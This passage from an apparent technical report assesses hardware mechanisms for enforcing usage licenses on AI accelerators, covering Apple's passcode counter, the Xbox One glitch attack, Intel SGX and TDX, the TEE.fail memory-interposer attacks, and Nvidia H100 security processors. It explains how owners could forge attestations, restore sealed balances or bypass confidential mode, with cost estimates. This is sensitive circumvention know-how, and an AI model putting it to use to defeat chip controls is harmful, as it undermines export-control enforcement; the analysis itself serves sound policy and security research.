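A lockbox guards a random value that the phone needs to decrypt the user's data. When the Enclave submits a value derived from a passcode guess, the storage component first adds one to the lockbox's counter. If the count now exceeds the maximum, ten on an iPhone, the component erases the lockbox. Otherwise it tests the guess, and only a correct guess releases the random value and resets the counter to zero. Because the count rises before the test, a thief cannot keep a wrong guess from being counted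 by cutting the power. An attacker who took over the Enclave could not rewrite the count the way Jacob and colleagues could have rewritten a TPM's state, because the storage component is a separate device that holds the count and enforces the limit itself.

A license meter could use the same arrangement, with the storage component counting hours or restarts and resetting only when it received a new signed license. But as with IBM's card, an accelerator's owner does not need the secrets inside the meter, so the designers would have to make some necessary function of the accelerator depend on a value that the meter releases. They would also have to ensure that the accelerator stopped whenever the security core's clocks stopped, or an owner could switch off the license check by setting off the voltage alarm.

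Apple's document sets out what its engineers designed, and does not report how well the monitors and counters stand up to a laboratory attack.

### The Xbox One, twelve years on

Game consoles are a closer match for usage licenses, because the manufacturer has to enforce its rules against the person who bought the machine. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, says that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. Chen worked on the Xbox One's security with Microsoft's hardware team and AMD, which made the console's main chip. When Chen gave the talk, the Xbox One had been on sale for almost six years and nobody had cracked it for piracy.

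The Xbox One, launched in 2013, contains a version of the same security core, still called the Platform Security Processor. According to the abstract of a conference talk in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft designed the console to tolerate breaks in the software layers above the core. Each layer has its own signature and uses keys that change between versions, so a hacker who breaks one version still cannot decrypt or run later updates and games.

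That strategy would work only partly for accelerators. Console owners want new games, so a hacked machine stuck on old software loses much of its value. An accelerator running old firmware can still train a new AI model, so its owner has little reason to update unless the license requires it, and an owner who has removed the license check can ignore that requirement.

The boot ROM was the only layer that Microsoft could not replace, and its engineers protected it heavily. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the executable code at about 19 kilobytes, small enough to review closely. The chip disabled its debugging connections, restricted which memory the code could use, and inserted random delays to make it harder for an attacker to time a disturbance.

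Markus Gaasedelen, the researcher who gave the 2026 talk, nonetheless defeated it by disturbing the voltage. His attack has to cause two separate errors during the same startup. Each attempt to cause an error succeeds about one time in a hundred, so both succeed about once in 10,000 startups. Finding workable settings took millions of trial runs. The attack gave him full control of the security processor and of everything that starts after it. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, reports Gaasedelen's statement that nobody can patch the flaw because it is in the silicon.

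The attack applies to early Xbox One hardware. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a slide deck by a Microsoft engineer, lists protection against such disturbances as a feature of the later Xbox One X. So Microsoft could strengthen new consoles, but those already sold kept the old boot ROM.

Twelve years would be a very good result for a usage license, because few accelerators are worth running for that long. But how long a lock lasts depends on how much people spend on breaking it. Gaasedelen was a researcher attacking a game console, while the attacker in Petrie's threat model has about $1 billion and is targeting chips that are each worth far more than an Xbox.

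The extra protection also added more work to the research than to each attack. If an attempt took three seconds, as on AMD's servers, a machine could make 10,000 attempts unattended in a little over eight hours.

### Ten thousand chips, one at a time

Suppose the company from the opening example has 10,000 accelerators whose licenses are about to lapse, and each chip is worth $30,000 to the company if it keeps running. The license check is in a security core like AMD's, and the company's engineers have worked out an attack, but they must still apply it to every chip separately. Unlocking all *n* chips costs *F* + *nc*, where *F* is the cost of the research and *c* the cost per chip. The attack pays if that is less than *n* times the value of one working chip, or $300 million here.

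With technicians at $100 an hour, the labor comes to:

| Hands-on time per chip | Hours for 10,000 chips | Labor cost | Share of the chips' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2,500 | $0.25 million | 0.1% |
| 2.5 hours | 25,000 | $2.5 million | 0.8% |
| One working week (40 hours) | 400,000 | $40 million | 13% |
| One working month (170 hours) | 1,700,000 | $170 million | 57% |

The second row uses the time Jacob and colleagues needed for a new device. At that rate, a hundred technicians would finish in about six weeks, and the company could spend over $290 million on research before the effort lost money. The labor would probably be lower in practice, because the 2023 study found that only about 30 minutes of the voltage attack needed a person's attention, and the researchers thought software could take over even that part. Having to attack each chip separately therefore protects the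 fleet only if each attack takes weeks of skilled work or often destroys the chip.

It does delay the owner. If the licenses expire before the engineers have a working method, the whole fleet sits idle while they look for one. An owner who expects trouble can avoid most of that delay by practicing on a few chips while the rest are still licensed.

The owner might also have to repeat the attack at every startup, because the boot ROM checks the key each time and modified firmware runs only if the disturbance succeeds again. Buhren and Krachenfels note that their microcontroller is small enough to stay inside a server's case and could repeat the attack automatically. Fitting one to each of 10,000 machines would cost about $300,000. Each restart would take perhaps an hour longer, a delay that matters little in a data center that seldom restarts its machines.

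Repeating the license check every few minutes would not help against this attack, because the owner has replaced the firmware that performs the check. Every later safeguard in such a chip depends on the boot ROM correctly comparing one key with one fingerprint. A second check would add protection only if it ran on separate hardware that the security core's firmware could not switch off.

An error like the one in AMD's Zen 1 boot ROM would be much worse for the issuer. The owner would only need to rewrite each machine's flash chip, which Jacob and colleagues say privileged software can sometimes do without anyone opening the case. The cost per chip would then be close to zero. The issuer could not repair the chips or recall them from an uncooperative owner, and withholding licenses would have no effect on chips that no longer checked for them.

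A boot ROM cannot be corrected after the chip is made, so its maker has to find the flaws before producing chips in volume. The maker of the RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot and hardware protection against induced faults, opened it to a public hacking challenge, and USENIX's *WOOT '25 Technical Sessions* (2025) lists a paper by people who worked on it. An accelerator maker could do the same with an early production run and leave out the license feature until the boot ROM had been through several rounds of attack.

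## Intel and AMD trusted execution environments: from disc licenses to the TEE.fail attack

A trusted execution environment protects software while it is running, whereas secure boot protects a machine only at startup. Intel brought the idea to ordinary PCs in 2015 with its sixth-generation Core processors, and the film industry later used it to enforce a license against the PCs' owners. Intel and AMD have since built similar protection into their server processors, which also host AI accelerators.

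### How an enclave keeps its secrets

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program set aside a private region of memory called an enclave. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, write that SGX aims to provide confidentiality and integrity on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. The enclave's developer has to trust the processor and a few enclaves that Intel supplies and signs, but not the operating system, the hypervisor or the motherboard firmware. This suits a license check because an accelerator's owner controls all three.

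The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the main memory chips, and adds an authentication code so that it can detect changes. Software cannot access the encryption keys. While the enclave loads, the processor computes a measurement, a hash of the code and data that the developer chose to include. Changing a single instruction produces a different measurement. The processor also records a hash of the developer's public key.

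Main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so SGX provides sealing for long-term storage. During manufacture, Intel burns a random root key into each processor and keeps no record of it. An enclave can request a key derived from that root key and the enclave's measurement, encrypt its data with the derived key, and have the operating system store the result on disk. Only the same program on the same chip can decrypt it. The processor can also use the developer's identity instead of the measurement, which lets updated versions of the program decrypt old data. A license meter would probably need this option, because otherwise it couldn't read its saved balance after an update.

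Remote attestation relies on Intel's quoting enclave, which uses a private attestation key to sign a report containing another enclave's measurement. A remote server can check the signature to confirm that a particular program is running on a genuine Intel processor. Van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin point out in *SGAxe* that only the attestation key distinguishes a genuine enclave from a simulator that offers no protection.

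### A license balance that the owner can restore

Suppose an enclave enforces the ninety-day license from the opening example as a balance of 2,160 hours. While the enclave runs, the balance is in encrypted memory. Before a shutdown, the enclave seals the balance and the operating system writes the sealed file to disk.

The owner cannot read or edit the file, but he can copy it. He can save a copy on the first day, use the machine for eighty days, and then restore that copy. The old file opens normally and the balance is full again, because sealing verifies that the file came from the right enclave on the right chip but not that it is the latest version.

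To detect an old sealed file, the enclave needs a counter that it can increase and that the owner cannot reduce. The enclave writes a serial number into each file it seals and accepts a file only if its number matches the counter. Intel offered SGX developers such a counter through its platform services, along with a trusted clock for enforcing time limits on machines that cannot reach a time server.

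The enclave should seal the reduced balance under the next serial number, advance the counter, and only then allow the hour of work, because the owner can cut the power at any moment. If the enclave allowed the work first, the owner could cut the power just before it was recorded and keep the full balance. With the correct order, if the power fails before the counter advances, the old file is still valid, but no work has been done. If it fails afterward, the owner loses at most one hour. Apple's storage component likewise counts a passcode guess before testing it.

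Intel's counter and clock depend on the management engine, a separate security processor in the chipset. An SGX license meter needs this hardware because sealing alone does not show whether stored data is current. The clock also runs on a battery. Intel's services let an enclave detect a clock reset, but the developer must decide how the enclave responds. Halting protects the issuer, but it also stops the machine of an honest owner whose battery has died.

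### Protecting a whole virtual machine

SGX requires developers to split a program into protected and unprotected parts. Cloud customers mostly want to move existing software without rewriting it, so Intel and AMD developed confidential virtual machines. Intel introduced its version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), on some fourth-generation Xeon server processors, and Google (2023) later reviewed it. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), the AMD Secure Processor manages the encryption keys and attestation.

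TDX still depends on SGX. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that attestation for both technologies relies on one Intel-signed SGX enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. This enclave holds a key certified by Intel, which it uses to vouch for the attestation keys on the same machine.

Servers also needed far more protected memory than PCs. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel raised the supported amount from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and that the redesigned encryption engine no longer protects the integrity of memory or prevents replay. An attacker with access to the memory chips might therefore put back old encrypted data, much as the owner in the example put back the old file. The new engine also encrypts the same data in the same way each time, the weakness that the 2025 attacks exploited.

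### An enclave that guarded films from the PC's owner

The copy protection on the first Blu-ray discs, AACS, failed because people kept extracting keys from players. According to the abstract of a 2023 Chaos Computer Club talk, the licensing body, AACS-LA, revoked the stolen keys, but people then extracted new ones from software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware. For 4K Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, AACS-LA introduced a second version, kept its specification secret and required stronger protection in software and hardware. Playing these discs on a PC required CyberLink's PowerDVD, Windows 10 and a seventh- to tenth-generation Intel processor with SGX.

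gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) lists a further requirement, HDCP 2.2, which encrypts the video on its way to the screen. The copy protection itself ran in an SGX enclave, where the disc's decryption keys were supposed to stay out of reach.

CyberLink's enclave received the AACS 2 keys from a server after proving its identity by attestation. This approach, attested key release, is the natural way to build a license with a TEE. The adversary here was the machine's owner, who had the PC at home, full control of Windows and unlimited time.

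### Fake enclaves and genuine keys

SGX does not protect against side channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from traces that a computation leaves in parts of the processor it shares with other programs. Intel left that problem to enclave developers. In 2020 van Schaik and colleagues showed that even careful developers could not solve it on the processors of the time. Their attack, CacheOut, reads data from an internal buffer as the processor moves it between caches. It required control of the operating system but no physical access, and it worked on a machine with all of Intel's published fixes. It could read an enclave's contents even while the enclave was idle.

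They attacked Intel's own quoting enclave. After recovering its sealing key, they decrypted its stored data and found the private attestation key, which let them pass off a fake enclave as genuine. They concluded that this made copy protection based on SGX useless, since a server would send its secrets to the fake enclave. Their case studies were the messaging app Signal and the blockchain service Town Crier, and they did not recover any disc keys.

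Sealing keys would be just as useful against a license meter. Van Schaik and colleagues could open an enclave's saved data, change it and reseal it, and the enclave would accept the changed version. An owner who could do this could write any balance into the file and give it the current serial number. A trusted counter would not help, because the file would look like the newest one.

Intel's attestation scheme also had an anonymous mode, in which a signature showed only that it came from one of a group of millions of processors. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore impersonate any of them. Intel recommended a different mode by default, which revealed when signatures came from the same machine. A license issuer would need this mode to notice if one processor seemed to be requesting licenses for five hundred.

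Researchers obtained the AACS 2 disc keys in 2022. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that PowerDVD still accepted processors without the latest security fixes. The researchers extracted the attestation keys from an unpatched sixth-generation Core i7 that was vulnerable to Foreshadow, an attack published years earlier. They then ran CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX. The key server could not distinguish this from a real enclave and sent it the disc keys, which would let anyone play the discs without SGX.

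CyberLink could have required fully updated machines, but it let customers keep watching films on outdated ones. SGX fixes usually arrive as updates to the motherboard's firmware, which customers have to install themselves. SGX.Fail found that manufacturers took almost two months to release these updates after a flaw became public, and that some products never got one. A license issuer would face the same choice with much more at stake. Accepting only updated machines would force honest owners to stop work while they waited for a manufacturer's patch, but accepting outdated ones would let cheats use published attacks.

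SGX.Fail's other case shows a risk for licenses that expire. Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, kept one decryption key in the enclave of every participating computer. The researchers bought a vulnerable PC, joined the network by following the normal instructions, and received a sealed copy of the key, which they could extract at any time afterward. The network's developers stopped admitting vulnerable machines in October 2022, but this did not affect copies already on disk.

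A model decryption key under a ninety-day license carries the same risk if the enclave seals it to disk. The owner can keep the sealed file after the license lapses and wait for someone to find a flaw in that generation of processor. The issuer can reduce the risk by having the enclave keep the key only in memory and fetch it again after every restart, but the machine then needs a network connection each time.

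### Disc owners lose their player

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors starting with the eleventh generation. Intel confirms on a support page that PCs with these processors cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs as a result. TechPowerUp (2022) reported that CyberLink could not fix this because it does not control the copy protection. Ordinary 1080p Blu-ray discs still played.

According to a CyberLink notice quoted by CDRinfo, Intel might also remove SGX support from new drivers and utilities, which could disable playback on older processors that still had the feature. A customer who had bought discs legally could therefore lose the ability to play them by upgrading a computer, while anyone with the extracted keys could still play them on any machine.

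An accelerator license built on a vendor's TEE would be exposed to the same kind of product decision. If the vendor dropped the feature or shut down the attestation service, the licensed chips would stop working through no fault of their owners. The license issuer would need the vendor to commit to supporting both the feature and the service for the working life of the chips.

### TEE.fail and the attacks on older memory

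Intel kept SGX on its server processors, and in 2025 researchers published three attacks on it within a few weeks. Each attack targeted the wires between the processor and its memory using an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | A signing key that allowed the researchers to forge SGX reports |
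| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes several addresses lead to one location in memory | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

DDR5 is the generation of server memory after DDR4. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the first two attacks as specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon platforms. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes and used less than $1,000 of hardware. WireTap's developers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and receive its secret key.

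TEE.fail, published on 28 October 2025, showed that newer memory did not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, then AMD's newest. Intel's announcement also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. Earlier work had estimated that a setup for watching the memory bus cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

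Besides physical access, the attack on Intel required control of the operating system's kernel. This is a serious obstacle for someone attacking a cloud company's server, but an owner attacking his own accelerator server already has both. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives the attack time as three minutes, while the forum post gives about fifteen. The difference would hardly matter to an owner who could work on the machine for as long as he liked.

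The attack does not break the encryption cipher. It exploits the deterministic way in which server processors use it. They compute something like

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*),

where *P* is the data, *a* its address in memory, *K* the secret key and *C* the encrypted result. The same data at the same address always gives the same result until the key changes. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, only two encrypted values ever appear there, and anyone who works out which is which can read every later answer.

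Cryptographic code creates patterns like this when it repeatedly reads entries from a small table and secret numbers determine which entries it reads. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation. SGX on PCs had resisted such attacks because its encryption also used a value that changed with every write. *TEE Anchor* gives the same explanation for Battering RAM.

Most importantly, the researchers extracted the provisioning key that Intel certifies for each machine. They took it from a fully updated machine with Intel's highest attestation status, "UpToDate". With that key, they could approve their own attestation keys and use any computer to sign reports for any SGX or TDX environment they described.

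The result on AMD's processors was narrower. AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but cannot hide traffic from a device attached to the wires. The researchers extracted signing keys used by OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. These keys belonged to the customer and were not the ones AMD uses to attest to its chips. Buhren and Krachenfels had obtained AMD's attestation keys from earlier processors by disturbing the voltage.

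Chuang and colleagues also tested software that runs AI workloads under Nvidia's Confidential Computing. They forged the host's report and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, a notebook server and a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran with no TEE protection. The researchers did not have to extract anything from a GPU, because the attestation did not reliably tie the GPU to the machine using it.

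Protecting the attestation keys alone would not have been enough. In a further test, the researchers skipped attestation and read a node's private key from its Secret Network enclave, which gave them the network's master key. Any secret that software uses inside one of these environments, including one that unlocks an accelerator, may leak in the same way.

### What Intel and AMD changed

Both companies consider such attacks outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption engine in existing processors. Schneier objected that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed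 to defeat.

Schneier's objection is reasonable for customers who believed the marketing, but the companies' position is a more useful guide for a license issuer.

The researchers had set up a bot that used a genuine key to produce fake attestations, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that servers would reject them. Revocation works only on keys known to be stolen, so a licensee who secretly extracts a key can keep using it. Servers must also download the new list, and Intel warned that a sample checking tool supplied with the bot would still accept the fakes because it used an old copy of the list.

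By September 2026 the underlying weakness remained. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that fixing it requires new processor hardware, and that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic. Intel had already discontinued the PC version of SGX, which had stronger encryption, partly for performance reasons.

An attacker may not always need physical access. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites a 2026 paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, on a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, a Zen 3 design from 2021. Such a flaw would let an owner collect keys from a whole fleet without opening the servers.

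Companies that rely on TEEs have responded by checking who holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe services that now check whether a processor is in a known cloud data center, or that admit only listed processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Intel draft published in July 2026, describes a standard way to do this. A platform's owner, or a cloud provider, signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named organization. The server checking an attestation can then match the machine's identity to its owner. The forum post reported that AMD had announced nothing equivalent.

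This helps a bank make sure its data is in a reputable company's data center. It would do much less for the issuer in the opening example, since the named owner would be the company suspected of reselling chips. The issuer could release keys only to a few cloud providers it trusted, but it would then rely more on their guards and honesty than on the TEE.

Endorsements can also remain valid after a machine is resold. Intel's tool for creating them sets a default lifetime of five years, although the draft advises issuers to keep it short. A server sold after one year could still carry the first owner's endorsement unless someone revoked it or the new owner reset the machine's identity. A new owner who wanted to pass as the first would have no reason to reset the identity.

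### A license built on attested key release

With these parts, an issuer could build a license for an encrypted AI model as follows.

1. The issuer's server sends the licensed machine a fresh nonce.
2. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys and requests an attestation report that contains the nonce, the software's measurement and the new public key.
3. The server checks the signature, the revocation list, the firmware status and the measurement. It then encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it.
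4. The software decrypts the model inside the TEE and runs it until the license lapses, when it erases the keys.

The server encrypts its reply with the public key in the report, so only the reported environment can open it. If the TEE is sound, the owner never holds the model's key. The software still needs a clock that the owner cannot set back, or it has to contact the server often and end the session if no reply comes.

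If the owner has extracted the attestation key from one of his own servers, he can create an encryption key pair on an ordinary computer and use the extracted key to sign a report containing the approved measurement, the right nonce and his own public key. The report passes every check, and he receives the model's key. He decrypts the model and saves it. When the ninety days are up, his software does not erase anything, and he can keep using the model even if the issuer refuses to renew the license.

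Short licenses do not help at that point, because he needs to receive the model's key only once. Giving each machine its own key does not help much either, since the decrypted model is the same everywhere and he can copy it to all his servers. The disc scheme failed in the same way when the researchers got the AACS 2 keys using a single old laptop processor.

An issuer might instead use the TEE to give each accelerator different permissions and refuse more than eight accelerators per host machine. A fleet of 10,000 accelerators would then need 1,250 host identities. Extracting all the keys at 45 minutes per host, WireTap's upper figure, would take about 940 hours, or some $94,000 of labor at $100 an hour. If each accelerator is worth $30,000 to its owner, that is about 0.03 percent of the fleet's value. Setup time and failures would raise the cost, but it would have to be hundreds of times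 higher to deter the owner.

The arithmetic also shows that attestation is still useful against a covert adversary. A firm that fears exposure has to avoid using the same identity too often, running machines that report from the wrong place, and using keys that might already be on a revocation list. But the interposer leaves little for an inspector to find, because it fits between two removable parts and the owner can take it out after use.

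### Workloads that need nothing from the issuer

Even an unbroken TEE enforces a license only by withholding something, so its power depends on what the owner wants to run.

| What the owner runs | What the issuer can withhold | After the license lapses, with the TEE intact | If the owner forges an attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Ultra HD film | Disc decryption keys | The film does not play | It plays without a TEE |
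| Another company's encrypted model | The model's decryption key | The model stops | The owner keeps a usable copy |
| A model with published weights | Nothing | It keeps running | He has no need to forge one |
| The owner's own training run | Nothing | It keeps running | He has no need to forge one |

Export controls and agreements on AI development mostly concern the case in the last row. A company training its own model already has the code, the data and the accelerators, so it can shut down the confidential virtual machine and continue training without it.

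The host's TEE could instead control something that every workload needs, such as the driver, the program through which the host sends work to the accelerator. The chipmaker could encrypt the driver and release its key only to attested machines with a valid license. For accelerators already in use, the owner would keep his present driver. For new ones, he would need to extract the driver only once, by an attack like TEE.fail, to use it on every machine he owned. He could also write his own driver, which would be slow and expensive, but he would have to do it only once.

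Only the accelerator can close those routes. To do so, it would have to check on its own hardware whether a driver has current permission, and reject the driver's commands if it doesn't. The host's TEE could still pass the issuer's messages to the accelerator, but an ordinary program could do the same, because the issuer can sign its messages for the accelerator directly.

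## Nvidia's H100: security processors and confidential computing in one accelerator

An owner can bypass a license check in the host's TEE by running the accelerator without the TEE, so the check has to run on the accelerator. Nvidia's H100 already contains several small processors that verify firmware, hold keys and control how the GPU starts. Nvidia added them to keep unsigned firmware off its GPUs and to protect cloud customers' data, not to restrict the GPU's owner.

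Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out how the H100's security processors work together. The processors that control startup determine whether the GPU runs, so they could in principle enforce a license. The confidential computing mode could not enforce one, because the owner can switch it off.

### Studying a closed system

Nvidia publishes overviews of the H100's security features but few specifications. Its diagrams show the security processors with little explanation of what they do, and most of the processors' firmware is closed. Nvidia's patents are more detailed, but their broad legal language could describe many different chips.

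Gu and colleagues therefore observed the processors from outside. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver and its memory-management driver, so the researchers added code to both to record exchanges with the GPU. CUDA, the Nvidia software through which programs use the GPU, is closed-source, so they substituted a modified copy of the OpenSSL library and logged the calls CUDA made to encrypt or decrypt data. They also read the host's memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host could, and compared their results with the patents.

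This method shows what goes into and out of each processor but not what happens inside it, so some of the roles described are inferences. Nvidia's public statements conflict on several of them.

### Four processors

| Processor | Location | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| CEC | A separate chip on the GPU's circuit board | Checks the GPU's firmware ROM before the GPU starts, and controls updates to it |
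| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | On the GPU | Starts first on the GPU and verifies the first firmware for the GSP |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | On the GPU | Initializes the GPU, manages its resources and negotiates encryption keys |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | On the GPU | Verifies and decrypts commands and data in confidential mode, and wipes memory |

The CEC, a controller made by Microchip, provides rollback protection and key revocation, according to Nvidia's product brief for one H100 model, quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024). Key revocation lets the CEC reject firmware signed with a key Nvidia has withdrawn.

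Not every board has a CEC. During a shortage of the part, Nvidia offered versions of six GPUs from the preceding Ampere generation without it. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these boards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. Nvidia expected the security built into the GPU to be enough for most customers. Key revocation would matter more to a license issuer, because without it anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key could keep signing firmware that had no license check. H100 boards may vary too. In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an Nvidia engineer describes the H100's boot sequence as starting with the CEC "if present".

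The GSP is the most natural place for a license check. The owner could delete a check from Nvidia's kernel driver, since its source code is public, but cannot change the GSP's firmware without Nvidia's signature.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into each H100's fuses. Gu and colleagues conclude that only SEC2 can read this key and that SEC2 produces the attestation reports. However, according to a 2023 Nvidia talk, the FSP produces them, and the engineer on the forum said part of the GSP's software signs them. Gu and colleagues think Nvidia moved functions between processors as the design evolved. They argue that this doesn't affect a customer's security, because the customer has to trust all three processors anyway. Anyone adding a license check would still need to know which processor can reach the chip's identity and counters.

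### From power-on to attestation report

The H100 starts in the following order.

1. The CEC, if the board has one, checks the firmware ROM and lets the GPU boot only if the contents are genuine.
2. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM, without the host's involvement, and authenticates its firmware a second time.
3. The driver on the host waits for the FSP to finish, then sends it the location of the GSP's startup code in the host's memory, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
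4. The FSP copies the startup code, verifies the signature and lets the code run.
5. The startup code copies the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.
6. In confidential mode, the GSP and the driver then set up an encrypted session, and the user can request an attestation report.

The third step resembles the one Buhren and Krachenfels attacked on AMD's processors by lowering the voltage. The host supplies the public key along with the code, so the FSP must compare the key with some fixed reference before trusting it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* does not describe that comparison. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* lists "fault injection countermeasures" among the features Nvidia added in the two generations before the H100, but does not explain them or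 report how well they work.

Once the GSP's firmware is running, the owner cannot replace it without resetting the GPU, as Nertney (2023) explains in the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. A license check in that firmware would therefore stay in place between resets.

However, the owner chooses which firmware to offer at each reset. The GSP's main firmware usually comes with the driver, and the host loads it from its own disk. This makes a license check easy for Nvidia to distribute, but an owner could keep an older driver whose signed firmware has no check. To prevent this, rollback protection would have to cover the driver's firmware files as well as the firmware in the ROM, but the product brief mentions it only in connection with the ROM.

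To attest the GPU, software in the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, which link the GPU's attestation key to its identity key and then to Nvidia. It checks with an Nvidia service whether any of them have been revoked. The GPU then signs a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of some part of its firmware or configuration, and the software compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version. Nvidia's Attestation Suite includes a remote service that can do these checks for the customer.

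If the values do not match, the software reports that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they match, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can start. This suits a cloud customer deciding whether to trust somebody else's GPU. Under a usage license, however, the user may be the GPU's owner, who would mark it as ready whatever the report contained. Revoking a GPU's certificate would cause verifiers to reject its reports but would not stop the GPU. An issuer could still demand a valid report before granting a license, although Chuang and colleagues showed that a report from a GPU in one computer can pass for a report from another.

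The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as Buhren and Krachenfels recommended for AMD's chips. An attacker who extracted the identity key, which signs the attestation key's certificate, could get around this by using it to certify any other key.

### Confidential mode and its off switch

Nvidia's GPUs already had a protected area of memory for decrypted films, and Nvidia extended the idea to general computation. In confidential mode, most of the H100's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot read. Programs process unencrypted data there at full speed. The GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out, encrypt anything leaving the region.

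The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer, an unprotected area of the host's memory. The driver encrypts the data before placing it there, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Results go back the same way. The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys for these exchanges from their shared secret, with 32 for the copy engines and six each for the GSP and SEC2.

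In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers, the internal settings and status values that the host can normally read. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the 16-megabyte register space, about 4.2 million positions, with confidential mode off and on. The share of positions that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94 percent in ordinary mode to about 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. Nvidia has not documented what those 1,042 positions do, and the researchers called on the company to explain why they need to stay visible. Similar hardware could protect a license's usage meter from the GPU's owner if Nvidia could keep it active outside confidential mode.

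According to Nvidia's post, the host can turn the GPU's confidential mode on or off with a command over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. The server's separate management controller can also do this. The setting takes effect at the next reset, when the firmware wipes the GPU's state and memory so that the host cannot read the last customer's data. A cloud company needs this control because it rents the same GPU to different customers.

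A license check that ran only in confidential mode would therefore be as easy to escape as one in the host's TEE. The owner could save his work, switch the mode off and reset the GPU.

Nvidia could remove the ordinary mode from licensed chips, along the lines O'Gara and colleagues discuss, but some customers would lose a lot of performance. The GPU computes at its usual speed in confidential mode, but Nvidia measured encrypted transfers between the CPU and the GPU at only about 4 gigabytes a second. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 switch between three language models. Without confidential mode, latency was 20 to 30 percent lower and throughput 45 to 70 percent higher. They attribute the difference mainly to encryption while loading models.

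A long training run loads its model less often, but it needs many GPUs working together. Nvidia's early software allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. A later mode supports several but does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between them. An H100 that always ran in confidential mode would therefore suit a small inference service better than a large training cluster, the main target of export controls.

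### What a hostile host can still see and change

Gu and colleagues traced six ways in which data moves between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. They found that most of the data and commands were well protected, but some of the information used to coordinate them was not. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

The driver sends the GSP its commands through queues in the staging buffer. The researchers identified 1,588 types of command and found that their contents were encrypted but the queue headers were not, so the host could see which entries were active. It might also repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the pointers to the next entry. A license delivered through this channel would therefore still need its own serial number or nonce.

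SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, so the signals it sends back to the driver are unprotected. When the driver frees memory, for example, it sends SEC2 a signed command to wipe that memory. The host cannot alter the command undetected, but it can tamper with the signal that the wipe is complete. A license scheme should not rely on such a signal as proof that a GPU has stopped.

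The other leaks were smaller. The researchers logged 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP and found that larger ones took noticeably longer, which could reveal their size. When they deliberately triggered memory errors, the host could see when a new error occurred, but not the details. SEC2's own command queue could be altered, although SEC2 should reject altered commands because it checks their signatures. The sixth path was CUDA's, and the researchers could not determine how well its closed software protected it.

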